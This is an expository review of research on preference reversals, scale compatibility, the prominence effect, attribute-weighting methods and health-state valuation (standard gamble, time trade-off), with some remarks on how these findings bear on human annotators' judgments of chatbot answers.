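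Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these by adding choices between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. Take someone who chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $3.80. If the fixed sum is $5, there are four possible patterns:

| Further choices | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot over $5, and $5 over safe bet | Choices go in a circle | 10% |
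| $5 over either bet | Long shot overpriced | 66% |
| Either bet over $5 | Safe bet underpriced | 6% |
| Safe bet over $5, and $5 over long shot | Both prices wrong | 18% |

In the second row, for instance, the person says the long shot is worth $6 but then takes $5 instead. About nine in ten reversals involved a price that disagreed with the person's own choices, usually because the person priced the long shot too high. Regret theory, which explains reversals by circular preferences, could account for only a small part of them.

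The method of payment also avoided an objection some economists had raised, that the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure gives people a reason to state their true price only if they treat risk as expected utility theory requires. In the study by Tversky and colleagues, if the draw selected the pricing task, the participant played whichever bet they had priced higher. Setting prices was therefore another way of choosing a bet, and nothing was bought or sold at those prices.

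One explanation is scale compatibility, which holds that an attribute counts for more when the answer is in the same units. Prizes and prices are both in dollars, so the size of the prize affects the price people put on a bet more than it affects their choice between bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed a more specific mechanism, in which people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downward for the odds and the possible loss. They don't adjust far enough, which hardly matters for a safe bet but greatly inflates the price of a long shot.

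Scale compatibility also predicts reversals between options that involve no risk. Many people would rather receive $1,600 in a year and a half than $3,550 in ten years. Yet when Tversky and colleagues asked what each payment was worth in cash today, most people put a higher value on the later one.

### Same values, different arithmetic

Preferences can reverse even when attribute weights stay the same. Goldstein and Einhorn (1987) proposed in their expression theory that people evaluate a gamble the same way every time but translate the result differently into each kind of answer. As Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) describe the translation in *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, people judge how far a gamble's worth lies between its worst and best outcomes, then give an answer equally far along the response scale.

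For example, suppose the safe bet pays $4, the long shot pays $16, and losing costs nothing. Someone feels that the safe bet is worth 90% of its best outcome and the long shot 35%. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rate the bets 90 and 35. But the price scale for each bet runs from zero to that bet's own prize, so they price the safe bet at $3.60 (90% of $4) and the long shot at $5.60 (35% of $16). The long shot gets the higher price despite its lower rating, although the person's opinion of each bet stayed the same.

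Mellers and colleagues proposed a third explanation, change-of-process theory, in which people value the prize and the probability the same way in every task but combine them by different rules. They add them when rating a gamble's attractiveness and multiply them when pricing it:

$$\text{rating}=J_A\big(k\,s(p)+u(x)\big), \qquad \text{price}=J_B\big(s(p)\,u(x)\big)$$

Here *s*(*p*) is the subjective weight of the probability of winning, *u*(*x*) is the value of the prize, *k* puts the two on a common scale, and each *J* is an increasing function that converts the result into an answer. Suppose the safe bet has a probability weight of 0.9 and a prize value of 3, while the long shot has 0.3 and 10. With *k* at 20, addition gives 21 for the safe bet and 16 for the long shot. Multiplication gives 2.7 and 3.0, which reverses the ranking.

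If people add prize and probability when they rate a gamble, a bigger prize raises the rating by the same amount whatever the odds, apart from any distortion in the response scale. If they multiply the two when they price it, a bigger prize raises the price much more when a win is likely. Mellers and colleagues had separate groups of students rate or price the same 36 gambles, which combined six prizes with six probabilities. The curves relating ratings to prizes were nearly parallel across probabilities, as adding predicts, while a multiplicative rule described the prices. The results contradicted both expression theory and contingent weighting, a formal version of the idea that attribute weights depend on the task.

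When the set also included gambles with zero and negative outcomes, the order of the attractiveness ratings changed, as if more of the students had started multiplying probability by payoff. This fits change-of-process theory but makes it harder to test, because a researcher has to know beforehand which rule people will use for which gambles.

In a related study, *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992) had 24 students evaluate gambles in four tasks (rating, buying price, selling price and strength of preference). The students were told they would play one gamble they had favored from each task, so they earned most by favoring the same gambles throughout. They still ranked the gambles differently across tasks. The strength-of-preference task was a graded comparison, and neither of the two simple rules fitted it well. A better-fitting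 model gave more weight to probability or prize when the two gambles differed widely on that attribute. This suggests that adding a grade to a comparison doesn't necessarily make it equivalent to a pair of ratings.

### How much can chance explain?

Lichtenstein and Slovic's test for random error assumed that people make mistakes at a fixed rate. More recent models let errors depend on how the two options compare, and treat a stated price as a random draw from the prices a person might have given. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, tested one such model on 60 people who made 90 decisions each.

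The participants priced some gambles in cash as usual. In another task, they started with a sum of cash and named the chance of winning a prize that would be worth the same to them. They later chose between gambles built from those answers so that, by their own account, one was worth more than the other. Choosing the one they had valued less counted as a reversal. Collins and James fitted the random-choice model to each person's answers and compared its predictions with what people did.

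| Answer in | Choice that contradicted the valuation | Observed | Random-choice model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Safe bet | 45% | 21% |
| Cash | Long shot | 3% | 20% |
| Probability | Safe bet | 17% | 23% |
| Probability | Long shot | 10% | 10% |

When people answered in cash, the model predicted roughly the right total number of reversals but an even split between the two kinds, whereas nearly all went one way. When people answered in probabilities, they made far fewer reversals, and random choice could account for them. Collins and James conclude that a mismatch in units explains the imbalance and random choice explains the rest. Their comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of units, because the tasks also differed in whether people gave up a gamble for cash or cash for a gamble.

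Fewer reversals didn't mean better answers, since two protocols can agree because they lead people into the same mistakes. A consistent person should answer 100% when asked what chance of winning $12 is worth as much as $12 in hand. Even ignoring small errors, 30% of participants failed both checks of this sort when answering in probabilities, compared with 17% when answering in cash.

Collins and James also estimated how strongly each person avoided risk under each method. People who looked cautious in their choices were no more likely to look cautious in their prices, and the rank correlations between methods were all slightly below zero. But people whose answers were more random under one method tended to give more random answers under another, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.64.

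### Judging an option alone

In the classic experiments, people chose between bets side by side but priced them one at a time, so both the task and the presentation changed. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students said that his assessment of the long shot had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and say how much they would pay. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. The question stayed the same, but some people saw both dictionaries and others saw only one. People who saw both would pay an average of $19 for the smaller dictionary and $27 for the larger. People who saw only one would pay an average of $24 if it was the smaller and $20 if it was the larger.

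Hsee argues that the reversal occurs because some attributes are hard to judge without a reference point. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. People who evaluate one dictionary separately therefore rely mainly on the cover, while those who evaluate two jointly can compare the number of entries. Hsee tested this with compact disc players that differed in how many discs they held and in sound distortion, a figure most buyers can't interpret. When he told participants the best and worst distortion figures on the market, the reversal disappeared.

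Changing the kind of answer and changing what people see can each produce a reversal. Scale compatibility can't explain the dictionary result, because everyone answered in dollars. The presence or absence of a second option can't explain the differences Mellers and colleagues found between ratings and prices, since people gave both for one gamble at a time.

If Hsee is right, factual errors in chatbot answers will often count for less in separate evaluation than in joint evaluation. A reader who sees only the Lively answer about leap years may not notice that it leaves out the exception for century years, but its charm is obvious. The omission is much easier to spot when the Plain answer is beside it. Joint evaluation isn't always the better guide, though, because it can draw attention to a difference that would never matter to a user, who normally sees one answer alone.

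### Ten years or twenty

Most of these accounts need at least two attributes, so that one can gain importance as the other loses it. Stalmeier, Bezembinder and Wakker (1997), in *Preference Reversals*, produced reversals between options that differed in only one attribute. They asked Dutch high-school students whether they would rather live ten or twenty more years with migraine five days a week. Of the 61 students who returned usable forms, 37 preferred the shorter life.

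The students had also said how many years in good health would be worth as much to them as each option, a question health economists use to value illnesses. Anyone who prefers ten years of migraine to twenty should give a higher number for the ten years. But 27 of the 37 students who preferred ten years gave a higher number for the twenty. Across all the experiments, some of which used advanced breast cancer instead of migraine, 79 of 103 people who preferred the shorter life gave a higher number for the longer one.

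Different attribute weights can't explain this. The illness is equally severe in both options, so they differ only in the number of years, and giving that number more or less weight can't change which option comes out ahead. The students seem to have used a rule of thumb that value grows in proportion to the number of years. In the cancer experiments, those who reversed said on average that 25 years of illness was worth 13.9 healthy years and that 50 years was worth 27.2, almost double. One participant explained, "One should take proportions here, shouldn't one?" This rule works when each extra year is welcome, but it gives the wrong answer for someone who thinks extra years would make things worse.

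Stalmeier and colleagues considered whether the answer format caused the reversals, since nobody can give a negative number of healthy years to a life they consider worse than death. But most of the numbers were well above zero, so people could have given the longer life a lower one. People also reversed in the earlier experiments, even though an interviewer found each equivalent through a series of choices between healthy years and years of illness.

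In the migraine experiment with 61 students, the researchers then explained the contradiction. All 27 students who had reversed agreed that their answers were inconsistent, and they rated their understanding of the problem at 7.5 out of 10 on average. Twenty-one refused to change any answer. Only four resolved the contradiction, by changing their healthy-year answers, and nobody changed the original choice. Stalmeier and colleagues take this as evidence that choices are the better guide to preferences, at least for severe illness. This evidence is fairly weak, because most of these students also stood by their healthy-year answers.

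### Revealed or constructed?

Economists have traditionally assumed that people have settled preferences and that a well-designed question reveals them. On this view, reversals show that some questions measure preferences badly. The best argument for this view is that reversals tend to fade with experience. In an early gambling study by Harold Lindman, people's prices agreed more closely with their choices by the sixth time they did the tasks. Grether and Cox (1996) studied repetition, feedback and several kinds of market in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, and found that reversals became less common when people valued their bets in a market with other traders. The economist Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis is that people have consistent preferences but may need practice and feedback to find out what they are.

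Slovic and many other psychologists think that people often construct a preference when someone asks for one, using whatever method the question suggests. As evidence, they can cite the people who understood that their answers contradicted each other and kept both. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students called his choices and his prices "two different models" and saw no reason to change either. The results on caution are even harder to reconcile with the traditional view. If people had a settled attitude toward risk, those who were cautious in one task should have been at least somewhat cautious in the next, but Collins and James found no sign of this.

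The market evidence fits both views. Traders may discover what a bet was worth to them all along, or they may learn a pricing rule that keeps them from losing money. To test which is happening, a researcher could give each of several groups extended practice with a different protocol. If people are discovering a preference, the groups should end up ranking the options in the same order. If they are constructing one, each group could become perfectly consistent and still disagree with the others.

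Neither view has to hold for everything. Someone can be sure that they don't want twenty years of constant migraine but have no idea what a one-in-three chance of $16 is worth. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, much of an annotator's work resembles the second case. People who pick the worse of two chatbot answers rarely find out, so they have less chance to adjust than traders, who lose money when they overprice a bet.

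## Do different methods give each attribute the same weight?

Psychologists and decision analysts have worked out how much of one attribute people will give up to get more of another. This is a more direct way to study how much importance each attribute gains or loses when the question changes, which preference reversals don't show.

### Choosing and matching

In a matching task, a person sees two options with one number missing and fills in the number that would make them equally attractive. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) compared matching with ordinary choice. In one problem, about 600 people die in traffic accidents each year. Program X would reduce this to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and Program Y would reduce it to 570 at a cost of $12 million. About two-thirds of the people asked to choose between the programs picked X, which saves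 more lives. Another group filled in the cost that would make X as attractive as Y, and more than 90% gave a figure below $55 million, implying that they valued X less than Y at its actual cost.

X saves 70 more lives than Y for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. Anyone who picks X values each life at that much or more. Someone who fills in $40 million would spend $28 million more to save the same 70 lives, or $400,000 per life.

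The contingent weighting model explains the gap by letting the weights depend on the task:

$$V_t(x)=\alpha_t\,f(x_1)+\beta_t\,g(x_2)$$

Here *x₁* and *x₂* are an option's levels on two attributes, such as deaths and cost, and *f* and *g* convert those levels into values. Both functions stay the same in every task. Only the weights α and β change with the task *t*, and the order of the options depends on their ratio. If the first attribute is the more important one, the model describes the traffic result as

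$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{choice}}}{\beta_{\text{choice}}}>\frac{\alpha_{\text{matching}}}{\beta_{\text{matching}}}$$

This is the prominence effect, in which the more important attribute gets more weight when people choose than when they match. Scale compatibility may contribute when the missing number is a cost. But Fischer and Hawkins (1993) found in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* that the prominence effect was much stronger than scale compatibility when the options involved no risk.

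Psychologists disagree about why people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they answer with a number. Slovic, in *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, argued that people choose by rules that are easy to justify, such as picking the option that saves more lives. Fischer and Hawkins think that a choice, which needs no numbers, encourages people to decide by the most important attribute alone, while a numerical answer encourages them to weigh everything. Fischer, Carmon and colleagues (1999), in *Goal-based construction of preferences*, attribute the difference to the goal of the task, because people give the main attribute more weight when telling options apart than when making them equal.

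The effect also appears when the same people do both tasks. In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2022), 1,217 Swedish adults considered two cancer treatments. One killed 1% of patients and cost a million kronor per patient. The other killed nobody, and participants filled in the cost that would make it equally attractive. Later in the survey, they chose between the two treatments, with the safer one at the cost they had given. If they had no preference, about half should have chosen each, but 90% chose the safer one. In a second problem, where the risk was paralysis, 94% did. Among specialists in health-care priorities, the figures were 81% and 86%.

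The researchers excluded many participants from those percentages, keeping only the 660 Swedish participants in the first problem and the 844 in the second who had put a higher cost on the safer treatment. The design also can't measure how far the weights moved, because someone who would switch if the safer treatment cost one krona more counts the same as someone who would accept ten times the cost.

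A lopsided result doesn't require a change in weights, because a person can give an attribute almost no weight and still use it to break a tie. In *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice* (Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues, 2020), 88% to 95% of participants treated female and male patients as equally valuable in a matching task. When those same people had to choose whom to help, over 80% chose the female patients. Tie-breaking is a less likely explanation for the traffic result, because nobody had made the two programs equally attractive beforehand.

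### Do ratings behave like choices?

AI developers collect ratings and comparisons far more often than matching answers, so it matters more to them whether ratings and choices give each attribute the same weight. Fischer and Hawkins found the prominence effect strongest in choices and in judgments of how strongly people preferred one option, weaker in ratings, and weakest in matching and pricing.

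*The Judgment-Choice Discrepancy* (Montgomery, Selart and colleagues, 1994) found that ratings and choices gave similar results. It gave 72 students eight problems with four options each. Half the students chose one option per problem, and the other half rated all four from 0 to 100. A separate group's answers in a matching task implied that two of the options were equally attractive. Of these two, the option that was better on the more important attribute came first 58–71% of the time in the ratings and 61–71% of the time in the choices. The other came first at most 29% of the time with either method.

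Everyone in that experiment saw the options together. An earlier experiment by the same team had found a clear difference between choices and ratings when people rated the options one at a time, but not when they saw them side by side. People who rate options side by side may privately choose a winner first. The later experiment used four options instead of two to discourage this, though the researchers couldn't be sure it worked. Recordings of some students thinking aloud suggest that the two tasks still involved different reasoning. Choosers said much less than raters about the two main options, and they talked more about the one they preferred, while raters talked more about the one they liked less.

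But rating options separately doesn't necessarily remove the prominence effect. In *Reasoning About Outcome Probabilities and Values in Preference Reversals*, Selart, Boe and Gärling (1999) had students evaluate medical treatments that differed in effectiveness and pain relief. In one group of 16, a point of effectiveness was worth an average of 1.85 points of pain relief when students matched treatments and 4.25 when they rated treatments one at a time.

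The size of that gap is uncertain. The researchers had to drop four of the 16 students because their ratings gave pain relief a zero or negative weight. Averaging ratios also exaggerates differences, since one person with a ratio of 8 and another with a ratio of 1/8 have an average of about 4. When the researchers analyzed the logarithms, which treat those two people symmetrically, ratios were still higher in ratings than in matching. Matching isn't a neutral benchmark, though, because its average ratio ranged from 1.35 to 3.47 depending on which of the four numbers was missing.

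The effect also depends on how different the options are. In Selart (1996), *Structure Compatibility and Restructuring in Judgment and Choice*, some pairs of treatments differed by 40 points in effectiveness and others by only 5. The less effective treatment always had enough extra pain relief to be slightly better according to the average weights from the matching task. Both choices and ratings still tended to favor the more effective treatment, but less so when the gap was small. If this carries over to chatbots, annotators may weigh qualities more evenly when comparing two similar answers from one model than when comparing answers from very different models. Telling some participants that they would have to justify their answers made no reliable difference. That counts against the idea that people choose whatever is easiest to defend, although Selart acknowledges that the instruction may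 have been too weak.

Ratings and choices can also diverge because only ratings allow ties. Across ten studies with 9,187 participants, Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, found that people favored helping female patients when they had to choose between projects, but not when they rated the same projects. Montgomery's and Selart's teams gave tied options equal credit instead of treating ties as a separate kind of answer, so a slight preference that people ignored in their ratings would have looked like a weaker prominence effect.

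The evidence for contingent weighting from studies of gambles is mixed. Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, tracked the eyes of 24 people as they chose between gambles or put a price on one. People looked more at the probabilities when choosing and more at the amounts when pricing, as expected if the weights had shifted. But Mellers and colleagues found that people combine attributes by different rules when rating and when pricing, which can reverse a ranking even if the weights stay the same. The two explanations are compatible, because people could look at different attributes and also combine them differently.

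### Asking for the weights themselves

Decision analysts, who help people with complicated decisions such as where to build a power plant, often ask for the weights outright. They usually assume an additive model:

$$v(x)=w_1v_1(x_1)+w_2v_2(x_2)+\dots+w_nv_n(x_n)$$

Each *v* runs from 0 for the worst available level of an attribute to 1 for the best, and the weights add up to 1. The table shows how a perfectly consistent person who gives accuracy 75% of the weight and liveliness 25% would answer under five common methods.

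| Method | Question | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Point allocation | Divide 100 points between the attributes | Accuracy 75, liveliness 25 |
| Ratio method | The less important attribute gets 10 points. How many should the other get? | Accuracy 30 |
| Swing weighting | Imagine an answer that is worst on both. Give 100 points to the improvement you would make first, then score the other | Accuracy 100, liveliness 33 |
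| Trade-off | One answer has the worst accuracy and the best liveliness. How accurate must an answer with the worst liveliness be to equal it? | One-third of the way from worst to best |
| Pairwise ratio judgment | Which attribute is more important, and by how much on a scale from 1 to 9? | Accuracy, by 3 |

In this model, an attribute's weight depends on its range across the available answers. If every answer is almost equally accurate, accuracy should get a small weight, however much the person cares about it. People often overlook the range. *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) cites a 1995 study by the psychologist Gregory Fischer in which direct weights failed to adjust to the range, while swing and trade-off weights did better. Asking annotators "How important is accuracy?" is therefore a poor way to find out how much accuracy affects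 their judgment of a particular set of answers.

Another problem with pairwise ratio judgments is that analysts often convert words into numbers, and the resulting weights depend on the scale they use. The usual scale converts "slightly more important" to 3, which gives the favored attribute 75% of the weight. The balanced scale converts the same words to 1.5, which gives that attribute 60%.

Several studies have had the same people use several of these methods. *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights* (Schoemaker and Waid, 1982) compared five approaches, one of which derived weights statistically from people's overall judgments. According to Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's summary, point allocation produced the most even weights and pairwise ratio judgments the most uneven, but all the methods ranked the options similarly.

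In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991) had 200 people weight the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites using four methods. These were the ratio, swing and trade-off methods, and pricing out, in which people put a money value on each improvement. The ratio and swing weights agreed most closely. Weights from pricing out didn't correlate with those from any other method, and people found it hard to answer the trade-off questions consistently.

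Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen ran the largest of these comparisons, with 407 people recruited online, mostly students. Each participant thought of three jobs they might take, picked two to five attributes that mattered to them, and rated the jobs on each attribute. Participants then weighted the attributes using five methods in random order. The weights differed, but the same job came first under every method for 69% of participants, and the full ranking was identical for 56%. For most pairs of methods, the top job matched more than 80% of the time. Participants were about equally happy with the scores from every method.

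The researchers think the weights differed largely because people stick to a few round numbers. Suppose someone considers accuracy a little more important than liveliness. In the ratio method, liveliness gets 10 and the next round number up is 20, so accuracy ends up with 67% of the weight. In swing weighting, accuracy gets 100 and the next round number down is 90, so accuracy ends up with only 53%.

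It is hard to say whether 69% is high or low. Participants gave their weights only once by each method, so some mismatches may be ordinary inconsistency. But when one job is best on every attribute, it ranks first whatever the weights, which raises the agreement between methods even if their weights differ.

### When a modest shift changes the winner

Suppose an annotator scores the Plain answer about leap years 80 out of 100 for accuracy and 50 for liveliness, and the Lively answer 70 and 68. The annotator considers accuracy "slightly more important". The two ways of turning that phrase into a number produce different winners:

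| Scale for "slightly more important" | Weight on accuracy | Plain | Lively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scale (3 to 1) | 75% | 72.5 | 69.5 |
| Balanced scale (1.5 to 1) | 60% | 68.0 | 69.2 |

In general, if one answer leads by *a* points on accuracy and the other leads by *b* points on liveliness, the more accurate answer wins when

$$w>\frac{b}{a+b}$$

where *w* is the weight on accuracy. Here *a* is 10 and *b* is 18, so the winner changes at a weight of 64%. A shift from 75% to 60% affects only pairs whose switching point lies in that interval. If switching points were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, this would be 15% of the pairs in which each answer leads on one attribute, and none of the pairs in which one answer leads on both. That may be why Schoemaker and Waid's methods ranked the options similarly despite their different weights.

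### Inferring weights from choices

Health researchers usually infer how much weight patients give each attribute from their choices, rather than asking for numbers. In a discrete choice experiment, they show people two or more imaginary treatments, each with its own mix of attributes such as waiting time and side effects, and record which one they choose. They then use a statistical model to find the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Health researchers often compare this method with a version of best-worst scaling in which people see a single treatment or health state and pick its best and worst features. In best-worst selection of AI outputs, annotators instead pick the best and worst whole outputs.

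Analysts can't compare the raw coefficients from two such experiments, because they mix the weights with the amount of random error. In a typical model of choice,

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(w_1d_1+w_2d_2)}}$$

where *d₁* and *d₂* are A's leads on the two attributes and λ is larger when people answer more consistently. The data reveal only the products λ*w₁* and λ*w₂*. If one protocol gives coefficients of 1.8 for accuracy and 0.6 for liveliness, and another gives 0.9 and 0.3, it would be wrong to conclude that accuracy matters twice as much under the first. It counts three times as much as liveliness under both, and people simply answered the second protocol less consistently. If the second protocol had given 0.9 and 0.6, the ratio would have fallen from 3 to 1.5, which would be a real difference in weights.

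The simplest remedy is to compare ratios of weights. Kim and colleagues did something similar for gambles. They fixed the weight on probability at 1, estimated the weight on the amount relative to it, and gave random error its own parameter. Another approach is to fit one model to the answers from both protocols, with shared weights but separate values of λ, and check whether letting the weights differ as well improves the fit by more than chance would. Coefficients from ratings are in rating points, so only their ratios can be compared with the ratios from choices.

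Studies that took these steps have reached different conclusions. *Best-worst scaling vs. discrete choice experiments* (Potoglou, Burge and colleagues, 2011) used both methods to value social care outcomes in England. The two sets of weights followed similar patterns, and most did not differ significantly after rescaling. This does not show that the weights were the same, since a small sample can hide real differences. *Is Best-Worst Scaling Suitable for Health State Valuation?* (Krucien, Watson and Ryan, 2017) found little agreement between the methods and some preference reversals, and the best-worst answers were less stable. It is reasonable to expect some disagreement, because a person can name the best feature of a health state without deciding how much of it they would give up for something else, but a discrete choice requires that decision.

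Rescaling by a single λ accounts only for error that affects every attribute equally. If people tend to misread one attribute, its coefficient shrinks relative to the others, and dividing all the coefficients by the same factor can't correct that.

### Accuracy and style in chatbot answers

No published study appears to have estimated how much weight people give qualities such as accuracy and style when they judge the same AI outputs by two different methods. The reasons annotators give for differences between their ratings and rankings offer some hints, but they don't measure how much each quality affected their judgment.

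The health and psychology experiments may not predict the result for AI outputs well. Their participants were told how effective each treatment was, while an annotator has to work out whether an answer is accurate. A low weight on accuracy could mean that annotators don't care about errors or that they don't notice them. To tell which, researchers could plant known errors in some answers, mark the errors for half of the annotators, and estimate each group's weights separately.

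HelpSteer2-Preference already has some of the data for a first attempt. It includes ratings of separate qualities and two kinds of overall judgment, helpfulness ratings and graded comparisons. A researcher could estimate how much weight qualities such as correctness and verbosity carry in predicting each kind of overall judgment, then compare the ratios between those weights. Because the annotators rated both responses side by side, Montgomery and colleagues' results suggest that the two sets of weights would be fairly close. A larger gap might appear if other annotators rated each response alone. The quality ratings could also be misleading, since an annotator who likes a response overall may score it generously on every quality.

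## How far apart are the health values that different methods produce?

Health services have to compare treatments with very different benefits. One drug may give cancer patients an extra year of life, while another clears up a painful skin disease without extending life. To put both on one scale, health economists multiply each year of life by a number for its quality, where 0 is being dead and 1 is full health. Ten years in a state worth 0.8 count as eight quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Economists then divide a treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings to get its cost per QALY, which a health service can compare with what it is willing to pay.

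This arithmetic works only on an interval scale with both ends fixed. Raising someone from 0.5 to 0.6 for ten years has to be worth as much as one more year in full health. Health economists tie every method to the same two anchors, dead and full health, so if procedure invariance holds, all the methods should give the same number for the same health state.

### One condition, four questions

Suppose a woman has back pain that limits her work and leisure, and she values living with it at 0.8. The table shows how she would answer under four methods if she were perfectly consistent.

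| Method | Question | Her answer | Formula for the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | You can live ten years with back pain, or take a treatment that gives you ten years in full health with probability *p* and otherwise kills you at once. At what *p* are the two equally good? | 80% | *p* |
| Time trade-off | How many years in full health are as good as ten years with back pain? | 8 years | years / 10 |
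| Visual analogue scale | Where does this back pain belong on a line from 0 (dead) to 100 (full health)? | 80 | mark / 100 |
| Person trade-off | How many people would doctors have to cure of this back pain to do as much good as saving 100 people from death? | 500 people | 1 − 100 / people |

Apart from the visual analogue scale, which is simply a rating, each formula comes from setting two options equal. Write *H* for the value of a year with back pain. In the gamble, the sure option is worth 10*H*, while the treatment is worth 10 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise:

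$$10H = p\times 10+(1-p)\times 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad H=p$$

In the time trade-off, 10*H* equals the number of healthy years, which she puts at 8, so *H* is 0.8. In the person trade-off, each cure adds 1 − *H*, or 0.2, and each life saved adds 1, so 500 cures match 100 lives saved.

In the gamble and trade-off methods, interviewers usually move the probability or the number of years up and down until the person has no preference between the two options, rather than asking for the number directly. This makes both methods a series of comparisons. A rating doesn't require the person to choose between options or give anything up.

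Answers to the other methods depend on more than how bad the back pain is. Answers to a gamble also depend on how people feel about risk, and answers to a time trade-off depend on how much they care about distant years. The person trade-off, which the health researcher Erik Nord has advocated, involves strangers, so answers also depend on people's ideas of fairness. Someone who thinks curing back pain could hardly ever outweigh saving 100 lives will name an enormous number of cures, which pushes the value of life with back pain toward 1.

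### The same students, five methods

In *The Comparability and Reliability of Five Health-State Valuation Methods*, Krabbe, Essink-Bot and Bonsel (1997) had 104 Dutch students value 13 health states in two sessions ten days apart. They described the states with the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. In the version they used, a person has no problems, some problems or severe problems in each of these areas.

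The students did the gamble, the time trade-off, paired comparison, and a rating in which they placed all the states on a drawing of a thermometer. They also said how much of their spending money they would give up permanently to be healthy again. A student had 700 florins a month left after fixed costs, and giving up all of it scored 0 while giving up nothing scored 100. The gamble, trade-off and rating scales had the same two ends, but the bottom was the worst health the student could imagine rather than death, so the values below can't be used directly in QALYs.

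| Health state | Gamble | Trade-off | Payment | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some problems with self-care, none elsewhere | 96.2 | 94.4 | 89.5 | 68.2 |
| Severe problems with usual activities and anxiety or depression, some problems elsewhere | 64.5 | 61.0 | 59.5 | 24.6 |
| Severe problems with mobility, self-care and usual activities, some pain, no anxiety or depression | 53.6 | 47.8 | 58.6 | 26.4 |
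| Severe problems everywhere except anxiety or depression, where there are some | 34.4 | 27.8 | 45.6 | 10.7 |

The gamble gave a higher average than the trade-off for all 13 states, by about 4 points. Ratings were about 25 points below the trade-off. *An Experimental Test of a Theoretical Foundation for Rating-scale Valuations* (Bleichrodt and Johannesson, 1997) describes this order as typical in health economics, with gambles highest, trade-offs next and ratings lowest.

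Despite the large gap, the order of the states was nearly the same in ratings as in the other methods. The average values from ratings and gambles had a correlation of 0.96, but only 0.48 on a stricter measure that also penalizes differences in level. The second and third rows of the table are a partial exception. The state with severe anxiety or depression scored 11 points above the one with severe mobility and self-care problems in gambles, and 13 points above it in trade-offs. In ratings it scored 2 points below, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, the near-tie suggests that students weighted physical and mental problems differently when rating, or that they placed all the bad states close together near the bottom of the thermometer.

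Averages also hide how poorly a person's answers under one method predict their answers under another. When Krabbe and colleagues correlated individual students' values for the same state, the overall correlation was 0.69 between the gamble and the trade-off, and 0.25 or less for every other pair of methods. Timing may explain some of the stronger correlation, because students did the gamble and the trade-off in the second session, ten days after the rating and payment tasks.

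Ratings were the most reliable of the four methods, and their values were the furthest from the rest. Differences between the health states accounted for 77% of the variation in ratings, compared with 65% for trade-offs, 58% for gambles and 49% for payments. Krabbe and colleagues checked 43 pairs in which one state was better on at least one dimension and no worse on any other. Students failed to put the better state higher in 3.4% of cases when rating, 5.5% with the trade-off, 6.3% with the gamble and 10.6% with payments. In the two pairs with the smallest differences, they failed about half the time with payments.

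The paired comparisons failed because the researchers left out the pairs with an obvious winner, a problem that also concerns anyone who builds scores from votes. Of the 78 possible pairs of the 13 states, they skipped 43 to save time and collected forced choices and graded comparisons for the other 35. They then tried to build a scale with a method closely related to the Bradley-Terry model. Small changes in the data moved the whole scale, and filling the gaps with the expected winners did not help, so they reported no values. The skipped pairs would have revealed little about people's opinions, but without them the data barely constrained the scale.

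### Why gambles give high values

The traditional explanation for the gap between gambles and trade-offs is that people value near years more than distant ones. Bleichrodt (2002) argues in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities…* that this is only one of four influences.

The trade-off formula treats every year as equally valuable. Suppose instead that the first five of ten years carry 60% of the value of all ten. If someone finds five healthy years as good as ten years with back pain, the formula gives a value of 0.5, which is too low because life with back pain is worth 0.6 to them. The gamble doesn't have this problem because the sure option and the successful treatment both last ten years, so the value of duration cancels out.

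The second influence is probability weighting. People tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller, and the switch comes at around 35%. In Bleichrodt's example, a person finds life in some health state as good as a treatment with a 70% chance of success, but a 70% chance feels to them like 55%. The formula gives the state a value of 0.70, when its true value is 0.55. Most answers to gamble questions are well above 35%, so the resulting values are usually too high. Trade-offs are unaffected because they involve no chances.

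Loss aversion raises the health values from both gambles and trade-offs. People appear to treat the sure option as their starting point and to feel losses from it more strongly than gains. In a gamble, a person with back pain risks losing their life, so they demand a higher chance of success. In a trade-off, they would lose years of life, so they give up fewer of them.

The fourth is scale compatibility, which also helped to explain why people overprice long shots. People answer trade-off questions in years, so they give years more weight and give up fewer of them, which raises the value. They answer gamble questions in probabilities, but they can focus on any of three: the certainty of living with back pain, the chance of a cure and the chance of death. Focusing on the certainty of back pain or the chance of death makes the treatment look worse and raises the value, while focusing on the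 chance of a cure lowers it.

| Influence | Gamble value | Trade-off value |
|---|---|---|
| Near years count for more | No effect | Too low |
| Probability weighting | Usually too high | No effect |
| Loss aversion | Too high | Too high |
| Scale compatibility | Either way | Too high |

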